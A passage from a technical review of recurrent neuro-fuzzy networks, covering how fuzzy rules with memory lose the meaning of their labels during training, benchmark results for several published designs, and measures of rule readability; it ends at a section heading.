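The label fits at the first step, but in the long run a steady level of 0.5 counts as higher than a steady level of 0.8. With a feedback weight of 0.4, the degree for a steady level of 0.8 eventually alternates between about 0.95 and 0.17 instead of settling.

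Lee and Teng write that prior knowledge can help choose a fuzzy system's initial parameters, but that the feedback weights don't come from human knowledge. They start all these weights at zero and adjust them during training. A person can therefore give the fuzzy sets sensible names before training, but a name stays accurate only while the set's feedback weight stays close to zero.

### Rules that remember which rules fired

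In RSONFIN, the network that Juang and Lin (1999), in *A Recurrent Self-Organizing Neural Fuzzy Inference Network*, designed, the memory consists of internal variables computed from firing strengths. Constantin (2002), in *A New Neurofuzzy Network for Selforganizing Control*, later used the same equations. There is one internal variable for each distinct conclusion. If F_k is the total firing strength of all rules with conclusion k, the internal variable for conclusion j is

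h_j(t) = w_j1 F_1(t−1) + … + w_jm F_m(t−1)

and a rule i with conclusion j fires at strength

f_i(t) = s(h_j(t)) × (the product of its membership degrees for the current input)

The logistic function s turns the internal variable into one more condition in the rule, which Juang and Lin write as "if x is A and h_j is G, then …". The input fuzzy sets do not change while the system runs, so "low" means the same at every step.

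The memory is also easier to describe than an ordinary hidden state because its description refers to rules that a person can look up instead of to anonymous units. h_j passes through a logistic function, so the Granada translation applies to it exactly. A weight of 4 on F_1 becomes the condition "conclusion 1 was active to more than approximately 0.55", and the interactive-or joins this condition with those for the other conclusions.

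A person who looks up those rules may still misread the condition. A firing strength of 0.4 can mean that the last input matched a rule fully and the memory factor was 0.4, or that the input matched to degree 0.5 and the memory factor was 0.8. So "rule 3 fired strongly a moment ago" does not mean the same as "the level was low a moment ago", even if "the level is low" is rule 3's only condition on the input. The internal variable is even harder to name, because it is a weighted mixture whose weights start as random numbers between −1 and 1. Juang and Lin print four rules that one of their networks learned, which assign values such as 0.84 and 0.54 to internal variables identified only by number.

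A simple task from their paper shows how much the learned solution can differ from one a person would write. Twelve points form a figure eight, and the network has to predict the next point from the current one. The path passes through the centre twice. It goes on to point 5 if it came from point 3, and to point 11 if it came from point 9, so a network without memory cannot predict both correctly.

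If a person wrote one rule for each point, the rules for points 3 and 9 would have the same conclusion, "next comes the centre". RSONFIN adds up the firing strengths of rules that share a conclusion, so the sum would not directly show which of the two had fired. The trained network learned the task with six rules and four conclusions for the whole figure. With so few, it must predict most points by blending several rules, and no rule simply corresponds to one point on the path.

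Juang (2002) changed the "then" part in *A TSK-type recurrent fuzzy network for dynamic systems processing*. His network, TRFN, gives each rule its own internal variable and a conclusion that is a formula in the inputs. The update is the same as above, except that the sum runs over individual rules:

h_i(t) = w_i1 f_1(t−1) + … + w_in f_n(t−1)

This removes the ambiguity about which rule fired. It also means n rules have n² memory weights to interpret, so ten rules have a hundred.

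Other designs feed each rule's firing strength back only to the same rule. *Dynamic system identification using a recurrent compensatory fuzzy neural network* places its feedback connections at the rule layer, and Juang, Huang and Lin (2009), in *A Recurrent Self-Evolving Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Neural Network for Dynamic System Processing*, use a local loop of this kind. In a common form of such a loop, the remembered strength F of a rule is

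F(t) = λf(t) + (1 − λ)F(t−1)

where f(t) is how well the rule's conditions hold now and λ is a number between 0 and 1. This is the easiest of these memories to put into words, because F is a fading record of one rule. With λ = 0.3, a rule that stood at 0.9 and whose conditions no longer hold falls to 0.63, 0.44 and 0.31. Some ambiguity remains, since a value of about 0.3 can also mean that the conditions have just become fully true for the first time. But a person who knows the rule and λ can at least say what the number measures.

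### Memory in the conclusions

Mastorocostas and Theocharis (2002), in *A recurrent fuzzy-neural model for dynamic system identification*, left the conditions of the rules without memory and put a small recurrent neural network into each "then" part. In simplified form, rule k has its own hidden state and computes

h_k(t) = s(W_k h_k(t−1) + U_k x(t) + b_k)

y_k(t) = v_k · h_k(t)

where v_k is a list of output weights. The system then averages the conclusions y_k, weighted by firing strength as usual. The actual design also has connections with time delays, so that older signals can enter directly.

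This arrangement makes it easy to see where each rule applies. The condition in "If the level is low, use network 3" depends only on the current level, and the fuzzy sets neither move nor depend on earlier firing strengths. But the system's memory lies entirely in the hidden states of the small networks, whose units are as hard to interpret as those of any other recurrent network. At the centre of the figure eight, for example, the same rules would fire at the same strengths on both visits, and the predictions would differ only because of the hidden states in the rules' conclusions.

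Smaller networks reduce this problem but don't remove it. *A block-diagonal recurrent fuzzy neural network for system identification* (2009) uses rule conclusions whose units feed back only within small blocks. This leaves fewer interactions to trace, but the blocks still have no names.

### How the rules appear

A program that learns rules from data has to decide how many it needs. Instead of filling a full grid of fuzzy sets, RSONFIN starts with no rules and adds them as examples arrive:

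1. The first example becomes the centre of the first rule.
2. For each later example, the program calculates how strongly the existing rules match the input. If even the best match is below a threshold, it creates a new rule centred on that example. The width of the new rule depends on how poor the best match was.
3. On each input, the program compares the new rule's fuzzy set with the existing ones. If a very similar set exists, the rule uses that one instead.
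4. The program compares the desired output with the existing conclusions in the same way. If none is close enough, it adds a new conclusion, together with a new internal variable.
5. After each example, gradient training adjusts all the centres, widths, conclusions and memory weights.

For example, suppose the only rule so far has a centre of 0.2, and an input x matches it to degree exp(−((x − 0.2)/0.3)²). With a threshold of 0.1, the value Constantin uses, an input of 0.5 matches to degree 0.37 and needs no new rule. An input of 0.8 matches only to degree 0.02, so the program adds a rule there.

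The method uses far fewer rules than a full grid. One of Juang and Lin's test systems had four inputs with 6, 5, 4 and 6 fuzzy sets. A full grid would have needed 720 rules, but RSONFIN created seven. Sharing fuzzy sets between rules saved less. Without sharing, seven rules with four conditions each would have 28 sets, and the network had 21. A person would need six different words for the levels of a single input, even with only seven rules.

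Constantin's controller for water bath temperature had seven rules, which shared four fuzzy sets on each of two inputs. After twenty rounds of training, its total error over 120 steps was 338, against 345 for an ordinary feedforward network. The errors were close, so the small rule base did not reduce accuracy on this task.

To determine whether to add a rule, Juang and Lin's program measures how well existing rules match the current input, leaving out the internal variables. Two examples with the same input but different histories therefore never cause it to create a second rule, even if they require opposite outputs. The two visits to the centre of the figure eight are one such case. The program relies on training the memory weights to separate them, and these weights are the hardest part of the system to read.

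The rules also depend on the order of the examples, because each new rule starts wherever an input first falls outside the existing ones. This doesn't harm prediction if training later corrects the positions, but it means a rule's location may not mark anything important about the process.

### How labels stop fitting

A new rule's fuzzy sets sit where the data are, so a person can often find fitting words for them. Gradient training then moves the sets to reduce the error. For a system that takes a weighted average, one training step changes the centre of rule k's fuzzy set by

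η × (target − y) × (y_k − y) × φ_k × (x − c_k)/d_k²

where η is the learning rate, y the system's output, y_k the rule's conclusion and φ_k the rule's share of the total firing strength. If the rule's conclusion would pull the output towards the target, the set moves towards the current input. If it would pull the output away, the set moves away from the input. The formula has no term that keeps "low" at the low end of the scale.

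Suppose a valve controller has two rules, "if the level is low, open the valve by 0" and "if the level is high, open it by 1". The fuzzy sets "low" and "high" have centres at 0.2 and 0.8, and both have a width of 0.2. At a level of 0.5, both rules fire equally and the output is 0.5. If the target is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1, one training step moves the centre of "high" down to 0.725 and the centre of "low" down to 0.125. If many examples require a nearly open valve at medium levels, the centre of "high" will end up near the middle of the range. The controller will work better, but the rule for "high" will mean "if the level is medium, open the valve".

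Renaming the sets after training would fix that case. Overlapping sets are worse because no renaming helps. Consider these two rules, each with a width of 0.2:

- If the level is about 0.52, the output is 20.
- If the level is about 0.50, the output is −19.

Together the two rules describe a smooth, unremarkable system, although they seem to contradict each other. Its output rises almost in a straight line from −2.0 at level 0 to 2.9 at level 1. Both rules fire to nearly the same degree everywhere, so their large conclusions almost cancel, and the small difference produces the slope. Neither conclusion is close to any output the system gives over this range. The weighted average allows this, and a training method that measures only the error does not penalize it.

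Juang and Lin found that training displaced their rules. They note that the final clusters in one experiment might not look like a perfect grouping of the data, because training had tuned each cluster's centre and width to reduce the output error. Their program partly guards against overlap by repeating its similarity check from time to time and removing unnecessary fuzzy sets. The check compares the sets' shapes, so it can prevent duplicates but can't detect whether a set labelled "low" still represents low values.

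Lee and Teng prove that their network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired with enough rules, and that its training converges if the learning rates are small enough. Both results concern accuracy, so they don't cover labels either. The first even works against readability, because the proof allows any number of rules. Later researchers have tried to measure readability and include it in training, with some loss of accuracy.

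### Results on a standard benchmark

Many of these papers test their networks on the same artificial process. Its next output depends on the last three outputs y and the last two inputs u:

y(k+1) = [y(k) y(k−1) y(k−2) u(k−1) (y(k−2) − 1) + u(k)] / [1 + y(k−1)² + y(k−2)²]

Lee and Teng, like Juang and Lin, give their networks only y(k) and u(k), so the networks need memory to make up for the three missing values. Fallah Tafti, Ahmadieh Khanesar and Teshnehlab compare several designs on this process in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Type-2 Fuzzy Recurrent Wavelet Neural Network*. The table gives the root mean square error on a signal that stays roughly between −1 and 1.

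| Network | Rules | Adjustable numbers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Teng | 16 | 112 | 0.0114 |
| Fallah Tafti and colleagues | 3 | 66 | 0.0168 |
| Juang and Lin | not given | 36 | 0.0248 |
| Fuzzy wavelet network without feedback, larger version | 5 | 43 | 0.0282 |
| Fuzzy wavelet network without feedback, smaller version | 3 | 27 | 0.0291 |

Fallah Tafti and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that their network performs better than the others while using fewer adjustable parameters. Lee and Teng's network has a lower error, and the other three have fewer parameters. A fairer reading is that error fell as networks got larger, and that two small networks of similar size did about equally well.

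The most accurate network is also hard to read. It has 16 rules and 112 adjustable numbers, or seven per rule. That is exactly what a rule needs if it has one conclusion and its own fuzzy set on each of the two inputs, with three numbers per set. Each input would then have 16 fuzzy sets, far more than people have words for, and each of the 32 sets would have a feedback weight that moves it while the system runs.

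Each rule in the three-rule network accounts for 22 adjustable numbers, so the network is more complex than its rule count suggests. It uses type-2 fuzzy sets, which give a range of membership degrees instead of a single one. A level might be high to a degree between 0.5 and 0.7. The range can express uncertainty about noisy measurements or the meaning of a word, and Juang and colleagues chose such sets to make their network more resistant to noise. Fallah Tafti and colleagues combine type-2 sets with feedback inside the membership functions, as in Lee and Teng's design, and with conclusions made of wavelets, which are short wave-shaped functions of the inputs. The condition in a rule such as "If the level is high, apply this sum of wavelets" is readable, but few people could predict what the rule will do.

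None of the networks in the table is an ordinary recurrent neural network, but Juang and Lin did compare RSONFIN with one, an earlier design called a memory neural network. On the same process, RSONFIN created five rules and three internal variables in 9,000 training steps. They report that it was more accurate than the memory neural network, with fewer adjustable numbers and less training. An earlier feedforward network, which received all five relevant values as inputs, needed 310 adjustable numbers and 100,000 steps to reach about the same error.

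Juang and Lin's rule for stopping training weakens this result somewhat. They first trained the competing networks extensively to get their best error, then trained RSONFIN until it matched that accuracy and continued until it had shown higher accuracy in fewer steps. This is a reasonable way to show that RSONFIN can learn quickly, but it makes a favourable comparison more likely. The comparison in the table has a similar weakness because the amounts of training differed. Lee and Teng report 90,000 steps on this process, ten times as many as Juang and Lin.

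The task also tests memory less than it might seem to. In both papers, the network receives the true latest output of the process at every step, so an error in its last prediction is not fed back as an input. Only its internal memory carries forward without correction. A low error is good evidence that the network can predict one step ahead, but it doesn't show how far the network would drift if it received its own predictions as inputs.

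Lee and Teng's test on the Hénon system, a standard example of chaos, gives some further support. After 100 rounds of training on 1,000 examples, their network had a mean square error of 0.0136, compared with 0.0186 for an earlier model of a different type. The improvement is modest, and the comparison again doesn't include an ordinary recurrent network.

### Rules for a place in a sequence

The internal variables in these networks lack names because training determines what they store. In *A self-organizing fuzzy neural network for sequence learning*, Salimi-Badr and Ebadzadeh (2019) instead decided in advance what the memory should contain. Their network learns several sequences, such as the pen movements for different letters. After receiving the first T samples of a sequence, it has to produce the rest. This requires identifying the sequence and the current position in it, and a separate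 part of the network handles each task.

The sequence identifier calculates a few identity numbers from the first T samples. The number i is the sum of the samples' i-th powers:

S_i = x(1)^i + x(2)^i + … + x(T)^i

After T samples, the identity numbers stay fixed. For example, with 20 samples of one full period, a sine wave and a square wave between −1 and 1 both have a sum of 0, but their sums of squares are 10 and 20, respectively. Each learned sequence has a fuzzy set centred on its identity numbers.

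The sequence locator describes the recent path with a row of filters. Filter i updates its value by

m_i(t) = λ_i m_i(t−1) + (1 − λ_i) x(t), where λ_i = i/(i+1)

so its value is an average of past samples that are, on average, i steps old. After the first T samples, the network's own previous output replaces x(t). A second group of fuzzy sets represents typical recent paths.

Each rule combines one set from each group and amounts to "if this is the letter a and the pen has just moved like this, then the next position is w". A person can understand what the rule is for without interpreting any weights, because its conditions refer to a known sequence and a stored stretch of movement that they can plot.

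The training method also preserves these meanings. The program first runs through the correct sequences and adds a fuzzy set whenever the existing ones cover the current path too weakly. Each new rule's conclusion starts as the next sample in the sequence. Gradient training then adjusts only the conclusions, so the fuzzy sets stay fixed. During this stage, the network takes its own outputs as inputs. The program reduces the error at one sample before moving on to the next, which keeps early errors from spreading through the sequence.

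Salimi-Badr and Ebadzadeh tested the network on three tasks. In one, two curves start at different points, overlap for a while and then separate. The network reproduced both after ten initial samples, whereas an ordinary self-organizing fuzzy network learned only one of them. In another, the network learned sine, square, triangle and sawtooth waves with four sequence sets and 57 path sets. After receiving one period of each wave, it produced the next three. It could also continue a sine wave that began at a different point in its cycle.

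The hardest task used nine handwritten letters, several of which begin with very similar curves. The network received 30 samples with added noise and generated the remaining 150. It learned nine sequence sets, one for each letter, and 172 path sets. Salimi-Badr and Ebadzadeh report that it identified and drew every letter with little error.

This is a stricter test of memory than the artificial process above, because the network runs freely for 150 steps. But the results appear only as plots, without error figures, which rules out a precise comparison with other methods. The network also reproduced sequences it had been trained on, and the only comparison was with a fuzzy network that wasn't designed for this task. An LSTM might have done as well or better.

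The identity numbers are also limited in meaning because they are sums, which do not depend on the order of their terms. This lets the network recognize a shifted sine wave, but it also gives the same identity numbers to two sequences that begin with the same samples in opposite order. The filters could still distinguish these sequences at first, but not after both had followed the same curve for long enough.

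The rules' wording also differs from their numerical meaning when the input is noisy. In the letter task, each sample received random noise between −0.3 and 0.3. Over 30 samples, this noise typically changes the sum by about 0.95, but the sequence sets have a width of only 0.2. By the published formula, a shift of 0.95 reduces the membership to about 10^−10. The condition "this is the letter a" would then be almost completely false, but its rules would still determine the output if the conditions for every other letter were even less true, because the weighted average depends only on how the rules compare with one another. The condition therefore means "this is more like a than like the other letters", and the network cannot indicate that a movement resembles none of the letters.

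The rule base is also large for nine letters. Each path set appears in at least one rule, so the network has at least 172 rules. In the letter task, a path set lists 30 filter values for each of the two pen coordinates. A person can follow any one rule by plotting it, but the rules record the movements instead of summarizing them. A tenth letter could reuse some of the stored paths but would still need its own rules.

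## Fuzzy rules that choose among neural subnetworks

A more recent design uses only a few rules and puts a whole neural network in the "then" part of each. The rules determine how much each network contributes to the output. Mastorocostas and Theocharis had already put small recurrent networks in their rules and trained the weights. Wang and Dang (2024), in *Fuzzy Recurrent Stochastic Configuration Networks for Industrial Data Analytics*, leave most of the weights random, which makes larger networks quick to build.

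### A reservoir of random units

A reservoir is a recurrent layer whose input and feedback weights stay fixed at random values. It updates its state with the same formula as any simple recurrent network. Training fits only the output weights, which turn the state and the current input into a prediction. Because the prediction is a weighted sum, least squares gives the best output weights in a single calculation.

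Random units are useful because each keeps a different mixture of past inputs. For example, two units without a squashing function might each add the new input to a fraction of their old value, 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. With output weights of −5 for the first unit and 5 for the second, the output is the previous input, plus 0.4 times the one before, plus 0.13 times the one before that, and so on. This is a rough memory of the previous input, although neither unit stores it alone.

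Wang and Dang scale the feedback weights so that the reservoir gradually forgets. Two copies of the reservoir that start in different states but read the same inputs converge to the same state, which researchers call the echo state property. If each step shrinks the difference by a tenth, less than 1% of it remains after 44 steps. The starting state mainly affects the early steps, so Wang and Dang discard the first 100 steps of every data set. Such a reservoir can't hold a fact indefinitely, whereas the automaton network of Giles and colleagues can.

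An ordinary echo state network draws all its random weights at once. Wang and Dang add units one at a time, a method they introduced earlier, without fuzzy rules, in *Recurrent Stochastic Configuration Networks for Temporal Data Analytics* (2024). For each new unit, the program draws up to 100 random candidates at a time, rejects those that would not remove enough of the remaining error, and adds the best of the rest. The new unit receives signals from itself and from earlier units but sends none to the earlier units, so their outputs do not change. The program then refits the output weights. Wang and Dang prove that the training error approaches zero as the reservoir grows.

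### One rule for each reservoir

The fuzzy version, F-RSCN, runs several of these reservoirs side by side and gives each one a TSK rule. In a chemical plant, a rule might be "if the temperature is about 80 and the pressure is about 3, then use the prediction of sub-reservoir 2". The centres of the fuzzy sets come from fuzzy c-means, a clustering method in which each example can belong to several clusters to different degrees. The algorithm takes these centres entirely from data, although Wang and Dang write that the rules bring prior knowledge into the network.

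At each step, every sub-reservoir updates its state with the new input, whether or not its rule fires. The sub-reservoirs' predictions serve as the rules' conclusions, and the output is their usual TSK average, weighted by firing strength. If two rules fire at strengths of 0.6 and 0.2, their shares of the total are 0.75 and 0.25, so predictions of 10 and 14 give an output of 11.

The conditions refer only to the current inputs, which have names and units. An engineer can look up the centre of a rule and describe it as, say, "hot and at low pressure". The reservoirs hold all longer memory.

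The published algorithm builds every sub-reservoir to predict the target over all the training data, including examples on which its rule barely fires, so a sub-reservoir need not specialize in the conditions of its rule. The sub-reservoirs are closer to several complete models of the same process, built from different random numbers. A separate procedure uses the firing strengths to update the output weights during operation, so some specialization could develop later.

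### One simulated process and two industrial ones

Wang and Dang tested the network on three tasks. The first is an artificial process,

y(n+1) = 0.72 y(n) + 0.025 y(n−1) u(n−1) + 0.01 u(n−2)² + 0.2 u(n−3)

where the network receives only y(n) and u(n) and has to remember the rest. The second is to estimate the butane content at the bottom of a refinery column that separates butane from naphtha, using five plant readings and the previous butane value. The third is to forecast the load on a power grid a short time ahead.

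The baselines were the same kind of network without rules (RSCN), fuzzy rules combined with networks without feedback (F-SCN), and fuzzy rules combined with ordinary echo state networks (F-ESN). The table gives test errors averaged over 50 runs. Each error is relative to the spread of the true values, so a model that always predicted the average would score about 1.

| Network | Rules | Artificial process | Butane | Power load |
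|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSCN | none | 0.0395 | 0.0679 | 0.5107 |
| F-SCN | 3 | 0.0567 | 0.0710 | 0.7189 |
| F-SCN | 15 | 0.0384 | 0.0661 | 0.6239 |
| F-ESN | 3 | 0.0464 | 0.0679 | 0.6338 |
| F-ESN | 15 | 0.0433 | 0.0664 | 0.6324 |
| F-RSCN | 3 | 0.0268 | 0.0556 | 0.5101 |
| F-RSCN | 5 | 0.0253 | 0.0529 | 0.4935 |
| F-RSCN | 15 | 0.0258 | 0.0531 | 0.5007 |

F-RSCN had the lowest error on every task. With five rules, its error was lower than that of the network without rules by 36% on the artificial process, 22% on the butane task and only 3% on power load. Three rules did nearly as well as fifteen, and fewer rules are easier to read.

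It is less clear that the rules caused the improvement. Averaging several models built from different random numbers usually reduces the error, even if the weights in the average don't depend on the input. Wang and Dang don't include the obvious control, an equally weighted average of three or five RSCNs.

Another weakness of the butane result is that Wang and Dang chose the number of rules and the size of the reservoirs by the error on a validation set that they made by adding noise to the test set. This probably makes all the butane errors look too low, though it may not change the ranking of the networks much. The estimate also uses the previous butane value, although plants want such estimates because butane is hard to measure without delay.

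The baselines for F-RSCN did not include an ordinary LSTM, although Wang and Dang criticize LSTMs for slow and sensitive training. Their earlier paper on the version without rules does compare it with an LSTM and several echo state networks. *Self-Organizing Recurrent Stochastic Configuration Networks for Nonstationary Data Modelling* (Dang, 2024) extends that version by adjusting the reservoir as data arrive, and again compares it only with reservoir and stochastic configuration networks. The experiments on F-RSCN therefore support the claim that it is a good reservoir network, but they don't show how it compares with the recurrent networks that people would otherwise use.

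### Rules that pick a translator

The subnetworks don't have to be recurrent. *Generative Fuzzy System for Sequence Generation* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) puts a complete transformer into each rule. Its system, FuzzyS2S, translates sentences, summarizes texts and writes code.

Fuzzy sets normally need numbers as inputs, and sentences differ in length. Yang and colleagues therefore use clustering to choose a representative sentence for each rule. The rule's firing strength is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the input and the representative sentence. In their example, three rules cover long, middle and short sentences, with representatives of length 25, 12 and 6. An English sentence of length 16 is most similar to the middle representative, and the French output agrees with that of the middle rule's transformer.

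Cosine similarity may give a less sharp choice than the labels suggest. If every word counts equally and shorter sentences are padded with zeros, a sentence of length 16 has similarities of 0.87 to the middle representative, 0.80 to the long one and 0.61 to the short one. Dividing each by their total gives shares of 38%, 35% and 27%. The real vectors contain more information, but if the shares were this close, "the sentence is of middle length" would poorly describe where the translation came from.

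Yang and colleagues compared FuzzyS2S with a plain transformer and with the pretrained models T5 and CodeT5 on 12 data sets. FuzzyS2S beat the plain transformer on all of them, sometimes by a tiny margin. It had a higher BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) than the largest T5 on a collection of texts from the European constitution (49.6 versus 38.6), but a lower one on the WMT14 news benchmark (11.2 versus 30.9).

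The rules that choose among transformers account for only part of the gain. FuzzyS2S also has a fuzzy tokenizer, a separate set of rules that decides how finely to split each word. When Yang and colleagues removed the tokenizer on the European texts, the BLEU score fell from 49.6 to 46.0. Removing the rules over transformers as well lowered it only to 45.6. On a code-writing task, the same two steps lowered BLEU by 1.0 and then 0.3, but they lowered accuracy by 1.1 points and then 3.2. Some of the rules' contribution may come from the model's size, since three rules mean three transformers instead of one.

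### Market forecasts from clusters

*A Neuro-Fuzzy System for Interpretable Long-Term Stock Market Forecasting* (Ožbot, Škrjanc and Štruc, 2025) reverses the arrangement. Its model, Fuzzformer, uses the neural network to work out the rules' conditions and keeps the "then" parts simple. An encoder made of LSTM and attention layers compresses recent values of the S&P 500 share index, a volatility index, the gold price and a Treasury yield into two numbers, which place the current market at a point on a plane. Each of the sixteen rules covers an elliptical cluster on that plane.

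The "then" part of each rule is a short linear formula that forecasts the index from its recent values and an input from the encoder. For forecasts 30 or 60 days ahead, the formula uses its own earlier forecasts as inputs.

Ožbot and colleagues also address a problem from the previous section in training, where two rules with conclusions of 20 and −19 could cancel to give a sensible output. On each training example, only the rule that fires most strongly makes the forecast and learns from it, so each formula has to forecast well by itself. Another training term penalizes overlapping clusters, and a third discourages clusters with hardly any data.

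For 30-day forecasts from 60 days of data, the best Fuzzformer had a test error of 0.032 on the normalized index, against 0.080 for the better of two LSTMs. But ARIMA, a classical linear forecasting method that refits its coefficients to each stretch of data, reached 0.031 and was also slightly ahead in the other two settings. Ožbot and colleagues note that an ARIMA model using four past values mostly forecast a constant. The Fuzzformer therefore did about as well as a forecast of little or no change.

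They attribute the LSTM's poor result to overfitting, and its error rose from 0.012 in training to 0.080 in testing. The Fuzzformer's formulas also build on changes in the index, which makes it easier to follow the index to levels rare in training. An LSTM trained on changes would have been a fairer comparison.

### Experts for different kinds of series

*Fuzzy-MoE* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is a mixture of experts, a model in which a gate divides the work among several networks, called experts. It replaces the usual gate, a small neural network, with fuzzy rules. The rules treat each series separately, so temperature and wind speed in the same weather data can rely on different experts.

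Two encoders each reduce the series to three numbers, one using short-term patterns and the other using the averages of successive segments. Each rule has a bell-shaped fuzzy set for each of the three numbers, and its "then" part is a small feedforward network that maps the past segments of the series to its future segments. The system averages the weights from the two encoders' rules and uses the results to compute a weighted sum of the networks' forecasts.

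Guo and colleagues compared Fuzzy-MoE with seven recent forecasting models on six public data sets, at four horizons from 96 to 720 steps ahead. The baselines included transformers, a linear model and a method built on state space models, but no LSTM. Fuzzy-MoE had the lowest error in most comparisons. Guo and colleagues highlight the 720-step forecast of electricity use, where its mean squared error was 0.203, 11% lower than the 0.228 of the transformer-based iTransformer. The strongest baseline in that setting had an error of 0.207, which Fuzzy-MoE improved on by about 2%.

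### What the rules leave out

Both the condition and the formula of an ordinary TSK rule can be readable. Khaled and colleagues describe TSK systems as collections of local linear models whose conditions and formulas an expert can specify. In a rule like "if the tank is nearly empty, the next level is the old level plus half the rain", readers can see when the rule applies and how the next level is calculated. If a reservoir or a transformer replaces the formula, they can still see when the rule applies, but they see only the name of a network in place of the calculation.

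Most of F-RSCN's parameters are outside its rule conditions. Wang and Dang found the best butane results with four rules and reservoirs of 100 units. With six conditions each, the four rules have 48 centres and widths, while the four sub-reservoirs have more than 3,200 input weights, biases and output weights, not counting the feedback. Common measures of readability, such as those Khaled and colleagues list, count rules, conditions, features and fuzzy sets, so a four-rule system scores as very simple whatever its "then" parts contain.

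As in the network of Mastorocostas and Theocharis, the rules don't show why the same readings lead to different predictions after different histories. Yang and colleagues concede that their system is still partly a black box locally because of the models inside its rules.

Conditions on latent variables, the internal numbers an encoder computes, raise a different problem because these variables have no unit and no fixed direction. Guo and colleagues write, "You can understand the rule without seeing the weights," and a rule such as "if variable 2 is between 0.4 and 1.1, use expert 3" is easy to follow as a sentence. But reversing the sign of the encoder's last weights for variable 2 and mirroring its fuzzy sets, so that 0.4 to 1.1 becomes −1.1 to −0.4, would leave every forecast the same while turning "high" into "low". In the Fuzzformer, one could even rotate the whole plane together with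 its clusters without changing the forecasts.

So any description of these conditions in words has to come from outside the rules. A person could collect the series that make a rule fire and look for what they have in common, perhaps a rising trend or a daily cycle. Ming and colleagues did the same work for the units of an ordinary recurrent network, and it may fail here in the same way if the series have nothing obvious in common.

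The objection applies more to some of these systems than to others. In F-RSCN, the conditions refer to physical measurements and only the "then" parts are opaque. In the Fuzzformer, a reader can inspect the formulas but not the conditions or the encoder's input to the formulas. In Fuzzy-MoE, both the conditions and the "then" parts are opaque.

### The case for knowing the regime

A person can benefit from knowing which part of a system is at work without understanding the whole system. Guo and colleagues argue that most explanations of forecasts identify the inputs that mattered but not the conditions under which the model uses each forecasting mechanism. Their design first identifies the regime, the pattern of behaviour a series currently follows, and then forecasts, so people can inspect the two steps separately. Wang and Dang similarly argue that watching the firing strengths helps people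 understand how a plant behaves at different stages.

This seems right for some purposes. If a butane estimate suddenly gets worse just as a rarely used rule takes over, an engineer could check how much training data that rule had and perhaps rebuild one sub-reservoir without changing the others. The engineer wouldn't need to know what the reservoir's units do for either step.

Wang and Dang's evidence consists of plots. On the artificial process, where the model had five rules, rule 5 fired more strongly at first, and rules 3 and 1 became more important later. They suggest that sub-reservoir 5 captures the system's initial state. However, the rules respond only to the current u and y, not to time. The test signal changes from a sine wave to a constant 1, then a constant −1, then a mixture of waves. The shift in firing strengths more likely reflects these changes, and rule 5 would fire strongly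 again if the early values returned.

The same test shows why a large share should be interpreted carefully. In training, u was random, which by the formula keeps y mostly between −0.5 and 0.5. When u stays at 1 in the test, y settles near 0.82, far from almost all the data used for clustering. As with the handwritten letters of Salimi-Badr and Ebadzadeh, the leading rule may be the one that fits least badly, so an operator would also need to see the original firing strengths to notice that the plant had moved far from the training data.

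Guo and colleagues offer stronger evidence. They deleted individual rules and measured how much the mean absolute error rose:

| Deleted rule | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| most active | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.044 |
| second most active | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| least active | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

ETTh1 and ETTh2 are hourly records from electricity transformers. The active rules clearly matter more, especially on the weather data, although 0.003 is less than 1% of the system's error on ETTh2. The test supports the claim that firing strengths indicate which experts the forecast depends on. It doesn't show that the rules' conditions are understandable, because even with an unreadable gate, deleting the expert given the most weight would probably do more damage than deleting the one given the least.

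They also replaced the fuzzy gate with an ordinary neural one. The fuzzy gate had a lower mean squared error in all 12 comparisons, by about 1% to 11%. This is evidence that making the gate out of rules need not reduce accuracy.

None of these papers tests whether people who see the rules predict the system's behavior better or find its mistakes sooner, as the DeepSeer study did with 28 programmers. The benefit of knowing the regime is therefore plausible but unmeasured.

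In Fuzzy-MoE, how much the regime affects the experts' weights also depends on a setting called the temperature. The gate divides each firing strength by the temperature, takes the exponential and normalizes the results. Since firing strengths lie between 0 and 1, at a temperature of 5 no expert can get more than e^(1/5), or about 1.22, times the weight of another. With four experts, a rule whose conditions hold completely would give its expert 29% of the weight, while three experts whose conditions fail completely would still get 24% each. At a temperature of 0.3, the first expert would get 90%.

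Guo and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.3 to 5 on one of the transformer data sets. The errors hardly changed, and 5 was slightly better overall, so on that data set an almost equal average of the experts forecast at least as well as a clear choice among them. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign that smoother weights help the experts work together, which may also partly explain why the fuzzy gate beat the neural one. But at a temperature of 5, expert 1 supplies only 29% of the forecast even when its conditions hold perfectly and those for the other three experts don't hold at all, so a person who knows which conditions hold can trace only that share of the forecast to expert 1.

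## What readability costs in accuracy

Researchers can compare the errors of two forecasting systems with a single number, but they have no agreed measure of readability. The overview *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* by Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011) attributes this to the many factors that affect readability, such as the number of rules and the shape of the fuzzy sets, and to differences in how people judge it.

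### Counts and checks

The usual measures either count the parts of a system or check whether its words still make sense. Both kinds apply to the rules and to the fuzzy sets, which gives the four groups listed in *A new algorithm for identity verification* (2016):

| | Structural counts | Semantic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | number of rules and conditions | how many rules fire at the same time |
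| Fuzzy sets | number of sets and inputs | whether the sets cover the whole range, reach full membership somewhere and stay distinct |

Rules of thumb for these counts disagree. *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (Khaled, Kaymak and Genga, 2025) cites one recommendation of at most three conditions per rule, another of at most seven, and a third based on the idea that people can handle seven items, plus or minus two.

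Another semantic check is whether the sets keep their order, so that "low" stays below "medium". Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, guarantee this during training by storing the corner points of the sets as a chain of positive steps, each measured from the point before. "High" could still spread down to the middle of the range, much as it drifted there in the valve controller example.

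Whether a condition has a usable name depends largely on whether the rules share their fuzzy sets. *FRULER* (2015) calls a system "linguistic" if all its rules use the same sets for an input, so that "low" means the same thing in every rule, and "approximative" if each rule has its own sets. Lee and Teng's network, which apparently has 16 sets per input, is approximative.

### How rule counts grow

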